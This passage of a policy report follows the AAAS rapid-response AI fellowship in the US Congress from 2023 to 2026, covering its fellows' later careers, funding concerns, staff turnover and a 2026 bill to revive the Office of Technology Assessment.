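The other four have left much less of a public record. Their host offices produced plenty of AI policy, but it is hard to tell what the fellows contributed. In August 2024, Rounds released a package of five AI measures, described in Mintz's *Senator Rounds (R-SD) Unveils Five AI Bills for Congress to Consider* (2024). One was the Consumers LEARN AI Act. Another would have created a center for exchanging biomedical data through the National Institutes of Health, according to Akin's *Rounds Unveils Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Policy Roadmap* (2024). Voglewede had worked at one of those institutes, so she may well have helped with that bill. But Rounds was already one of the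 Senate's most active members on AI and had another AI fellow before she arrived, so he might have proposed it without her.

The package also shows that the cohort shared little common ground, as its members' offices wanted different things. Rounds wanted financial regulators to set up "sandboxes" where companies could test AI projects, while Booth wanted to extend regulators' authority over the companies that supply the AI.

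Three of the six went to universities after the fellowship:

- Booth became an assistant professor at Brown University, where she studies how people specify what AI systems should do. Her funders include the UK AI Security Institute, according to MIT's *Serena Booth*.
- Bailey Lee returned to Stanford as a senior lecturer. Her courses include one on equity and governance in AI, according to Stanford University's *Cynthia Bailey*.
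- Wagstaff went back to Oregon State, where she advises the university's libraries on AI. She also serves on AI policy groups at the AAAI and the American Library Association.

Feliz joined the Department of Homeland Security as a senior specialist in AI policy and governance, according to WB Collaborative's *Soribel Feliz*. It is unclear where Stafford and Voglewede went.

As far as their biographies show, none of these four took a job at an AI company straight after the fellowship. That is mildly reassuring, given the worry that fellows might try to please a future employer. But none of them stayed in Congress either, which supports Kosar's objection that fellows leave and take their knowledge with them. Universities got some of the benefit instead. Booth says the year shaped her research, and Wagstaff now teaches other scientists how to approach Congress. Senate rules say a fellowship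 should mainly educate the fellow, and it clearly educated both of them.

AAAS does not appear to have published an evaluation of the cohort. A good evaluation would be hard to do, since most of a fellow's advice is private and a bill has many authors. AAAS could use the offices that wanted a fellow and did not get one as a comparison group, and ask them how they handled the same AI bills. The comparison would be imperfect, because fellows probably pick the offices that are already most active on their subject.

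## How the emergency cohort became a regular programme, 2024 to 2026

AAAS recruited a second cohort without waiting for an evaluation. It assembled the group in the spring of 2024, according to UC Santa Cruz, while the first six fellows were still in the Senate. The new fellows had months to prepare, whereas Wagstaff had had twelve days.

### The 2024-25 cohort

AAAS kept the first year's looser entry requirements, so a doctorate was still not essential, according to *Taking your Technical Expertise to AI Policy*, Oregon State's invitation to an online talk by three of the first fellows. Applicants had to be US citizens. They did not need government experience, though AAAS particularly welcomed people who had dealt with political, social or regulatory problems. Former STPF fellows could apply, as could current fellows who had not yet committed to a placement for the coming year.

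The only confirmed member of this cohort is Dan Turner-Evans, an assistant professor of biology at UC Santa Cruz. He had worked on solar energy for his doctorate in applied physics and then moved into neuroscience, so AAAS was still interpreting "AI expert" broadly. He had also co-founded two policy groups in Virginia, one that supports congressional candidates who favor evidence-based policy and one that campaigns to move the state off fossil fuels. AAAS evidently did not exclude people with political commitments.

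Turner-Evans was to start on 30 September 2024 with the majority staff of the Senate Appropriations Subcommittee on Energy and Water Development, working on energy technology and the use of AI in the areas the subcommittee covers. This was a new kind of posting for the programme, because an appropriations subcommittee decides how much money agencies get, while the first six fellows had worked mainly on bills that would set rules or start programmes. One of Turner-Evans's own worries about AI was the energy needed to train and run the models, which was within the subcommittee's subject, though his other worries, such as biased models, lost jobs and deepfakes, were mostly outside it.

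Democrats held the Senate majority in September 2024, but Republicans took over in January 2025, about three months after Turner-Evans arrived. It is unclear whether he stayed with the Democratic staff, who were now in the minority.

The size of the cohort is also unknown, though six would match the years on either side. K. Joel Berry, a recently retired professor of mechanical engineering, is a possible second member, but on the current evidence he probably did not belong to it. He was writing bills that year for Senator Mark Kelly, who had hosted Wagstaff the year before. That is weak evidence of membership, since Kelly may have just wanted another scientist. AAAS's *Sci on the Fly* (2025), a podcast by and about its fellows, introduces Berry only as a congressional fellow. In both 2023-24 and 2025-26, the AI cohort made up only six of the 38 AAAS fellows in Congress.

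Working on AI does not show that a fellow belonged to the AI cohort. Adriana Bankston, a fellow, wrote in November 2024 that her team had signed on to a bill on AI education, but AAAS (2024), which reprinted her post, did not describe her as a member of the cohort.

### More than 230 candidates for six places

For 2025-26 AAAS chose six AI fellows from more than 230 candidates, according to Wood (2025), writing for the University of Texas at San Antonio. The acceptance rate was about 2.6 percent, down from about 4.6 percent in the first year. The drop does not necessarily mean that more scientists wanted to work in Congress, because in 2023 people had only two weeks in midsummer to hear about the fellowship and apply.

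One of the six was Guenevere Chen, an associate professor of electrical engineering at the university, whose recent research is on protecting systems that use AI from cyberattacks. After the usual two-week orientation and a round of interviews, she joined the office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Her subject was AI and health, and her term ran from 2 September 2025 to 31 August 2026. It is unclear who the other five were or where they worked.

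Chen's account of her selection bears on the dispute over company money. Her interviewers included corporate chief technology officers and chief information officers, along with lawyers, former fellows and research scientists. AAAS's main defense in 2023 was that the companies funding the cohort had no say in who became a fellow. That could still be true, because it is unclear which companies the executives worked for and whether those companies gave money. But even a technology company that doesn't fund the cohort can have an interest in who advises the Senate, so AAAS would do well to name the employers of any executives who help choose fellows.

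The AI cohort stayed the same size while the wider fellowship programme shrank. AAAS welcomed 291 fellows in September 2024 (AAAS, 2024). According to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026), the next class had 148. Of these, 102 were in the executive branch, down from 237 in 2023-24, and 38 were in Congress, the same as in 2023-24.

AAAS gives no reason for the fall. It warns that the size of a class fluctuates in the first few months, partly because some fellows wait for security clearances, but that seems unlikely to account for a drop of nearly half. A likelier explanation is that executive agencies support their own fellows, and many of these agencies lost staff and money in 2025. Congressional fellows were less exposed because they depend on outside sponsors. AAAS named itself, its partner societies and the Moore Foundation among the sponsors of the whole class,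 but did not say who paid for the AI fellows.

AAAS also slightly changed its description of the AI fellows' work. The 2025-26 list covered privacy, intellectual property, employment and innovation, but no longer included AI ethics, human rights and algorithmic risk, which had all been on the 2023 list. The new list would probably be more acceptable to the Republicans who now controlled both chambers, but it comes from a press release template and may not have changed the fellows' work.

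### From rapid response to a yearly track

At the end of 2024, AAAS had not yet settled on AI as a permanent subject. Rashada Alexander, the STPF's director, used the AAAS newsletter to ask former fellows what the next rapid response cohort should focus on and where the programme could be "pre-emptively smart". She was treating "rapid response" as a method that AAAS could apply to other urgent subjects, but the next cohort also focused on AI.

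In September 2025 AAAS renamed the group the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI (LB-AI) for the 2026-27 round and let people apply for it directly through the ordinary STPF application, which opened on 1 September. The notice posted by Vanderbilt University gave no separate entry requirements for the track, so it is unclear whether a bachelor's degree with five years of experience is still enough.

The change made the programme slower. In 2023, orientation began about six weeks after the call for candidates. Under the new timetable, someone who applied in September 2025 would start about a year later. The cohort now follows AAAS's yearly cycle, though Craig Mundie had proposed the cohort because that cycle was too slow for Congress.

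This is less of a loss than it sounds because the track supplies new specialists every September, which avoids the gap that worried him. The slower timetable also suits people who need to arrange leave or move a family. But AAAS would need another special call if Congress suddenly wanted expertise that the current fellows lacked.

AAAS also asked for nominees from a range of disciplines, career stages and sectors, "including from industry". This was not much of a change, since two of the first six fellows had worked at big technology companies. In the same notice AAAS advertised its Pathways to Policy Fellowship, which places scientists in nonprofits, think tanks and companies to learn about policy.

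The names and host offices of the 2026-27 fellows do not appear to be public. If the fellows followed the usual calendar, they started in September 2026, and their year covers the end of the 119th Congress and the first eight months of the 120th. It is unclear whether AAAS is offering the AI track again for 2027-28.

### The problem of turnover

Bringing in new fellows every year only partly addresses Kevin Kosar's objection that fellows leave before Congress can build expertise. An office can replace a departing fellow, but the replacement has to learn the job from the beginning. Kosar, whose view was that Congress gets what it pays for, told Bordelon that bringing people in for a short time was "not really directly addressing the problem".

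The usual reply, which Senator Ron Wyden's aide also gave, is that fellowships train future staff, so the year is something like a long job interview. TechCongress has the best figures on how often fellows become staff. *From Fellows to Staffers*, which it published in December 2025, counts 130 fellows placed in Congress and 35 who went on to full-time jobs as congressional staff, five of them that year. That is 27 percent, a little below the "just under a third" that TechCongress founder Travis Moore gave in 2023. The 35 seems to include everyone hired since the programme began, so some may have left Congress by now.

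Moore estimates that two-thirds of fellows would like to stay, which would mean about 87 of the 130 wanted a job in Congress. Some 50 of them did not get one, even though fellowships are evidently good at finding people who want to do this work.

Of the five who stayed in 2025, two took jobs with committees. Ilona Bodnar advises the Senate homeland security committee on emerging technologies and cybersecurity, and Rahul Hebbar works on export controls and technology standards for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other three went to personal offices. One of them, Connor Sandagata, works for Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and data center permits.

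AAAS does not seem to publish a comparable figure. It says only that "many" of its fellows remain in policy at the federal, state, regional or international level. By that measure, Soribel Feliz's job at the Department of Homeland Security counts as a success, even though she left Congress. None of the four members of the first AI cohort whose next jobs are known stayed in Congress. Four people are too few to show that AAAS does worse than TechCongress. Even if each had TechCongress's 27 percent chance of staying, the chance that all four would leave would be more than a quarter.

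There are better reasons to expect a lower rate at AAAS. TechCongress looks for early- and mid-career technologists, while several of AAAS's AI fellows have been professors with posts to go back to. Chen had won a $3.1 million Department of Energy grant early in 2025, and she told Wood about the research and courses she planned "when I return". UC Santa Cruz described Turner-Evans's fellowship as an academic year in Washington. A fellow from a company has to resign before starting and has no job waiting, so the call for industry nominees might raise the number who stay, but it might equally raise the number who go back to industry with good contacts in the Senate.

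Some of a fellow's work outlasts the fellowship. The AI literacy bill of 2025 kept much of the wording of an earlier bill that Wagstaff had helped to write, even though she had left months before. But when a lobbyist proposes a small change to a definition, someone in the office has to know why the definition was there, and the bill's text doesn't show this. Kosar's objection still holds for this part of the work.

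### A fellow on the payroll

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is trying to hire an AI fellow for his personal staff in the Congress that begins in January 2027, Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is*. He wants someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security. Irwin could find no one employed directly by a House member to work only on AI. Moran told her that staffers in other offices handle AI as "one of multiple things", and that his fellow would be an addition to his legislative staff.

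The experience of TechCongress's alumni supports his point. Dhruv Kathuria, one of the five who stayed in 2025, covers emerging technologies for Representative Jan Schakowsky, along with labor, trade, consumer protection and telecommunications.

Moran has more use for a specialist than most members because he works on AI legislation but does not sit on the committees that handle most major AI bills. In June 2026 he introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make the developers of the most advanced AI report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. The next month he co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, which would require leading AI companies to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models. His committee assignments leave him largely without the usual source of technical knowledge in Congress. According to Irwin, that knowledge usually starts with committee staff, who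 brief the committee's members, and personal staff then adapt it to each member's priorities.

Irwin's description suggests that Moran's office pays the salary. If so, the argument about outside funders doesn't apply to the post, but turnover may still be a problem. Moran calls the job a fellowship, it is unclear how long it will last, and any expertise in a personal office is lost when the member leaves.

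Committee experts are not permanent either. The majority party hires most of them, Irwin noted, so the Democrats, who won the House in November 2026, will choose most of the House's committee experts in the new Congress. Part of Kosar's complaint about fellows therefore also applies to ordinary congressional staff, who, regardless of their expertise, can lose their jobs after an election.

### The bill to revive the technology office

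A nonpartisan agency would survive a change of majority. On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, which would bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, closed in 1995, under a new name. Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons. Mark Takano said that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future". Sean Casten said he is confident that he can judge energy technology, but not cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. The same problem applies to fellows, because having one AI specialist leaves an office no better prepared for a bill on gene drives.

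The new office would answer urgent questions through a fast track and write longer assessments of technologies whose effects will take years to appear, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*. The fast track looks like a response to the old complaint that the original office's reports came too late to be useful. Takano also wants the office to give members feedback on legislation, which is much of what an AI fellow does now. Both parties would help govern it, as they did the original office, whose board had twelve members of Congress, six from each chamber, divided equally between the parties.

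Supporters of the bill also see value in fellowships. Kate Kohn, in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), calls programmes such as TechCongress "a good start". But she worries that AI companies' lobbyists are offering Congress their own draft bills, and that members have too little expertise to judge them. Fellows can help assess these drafts, but only in the offices where they work. A central office could examine a draft once and give every committee the same analysis.

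The bill has support beyond its sponsors. On 19 November the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published a letter from a coalition asking the leaders of both parties in both chambers to restart the office (*Coalition Letter*, 2026). But Congress has considered restarting the office before. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reported that the bill had been "introduced once more". *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed* (Cahlink, 2019) covered an earlier proposal by House Democrats to give the office $6 million, but the final spending law included no money for it.

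Money is probably the main obstacle again. The 1972 law is still in force, so passing a new one without an appropriation would achieve very little. The $6 million in the 2019 plan was about ten times the estimated stipends of the six AI fellows, which outside donors paid. Unless it passes, the bill will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027. The sponsors introduced it only about two months before that date, so they will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.
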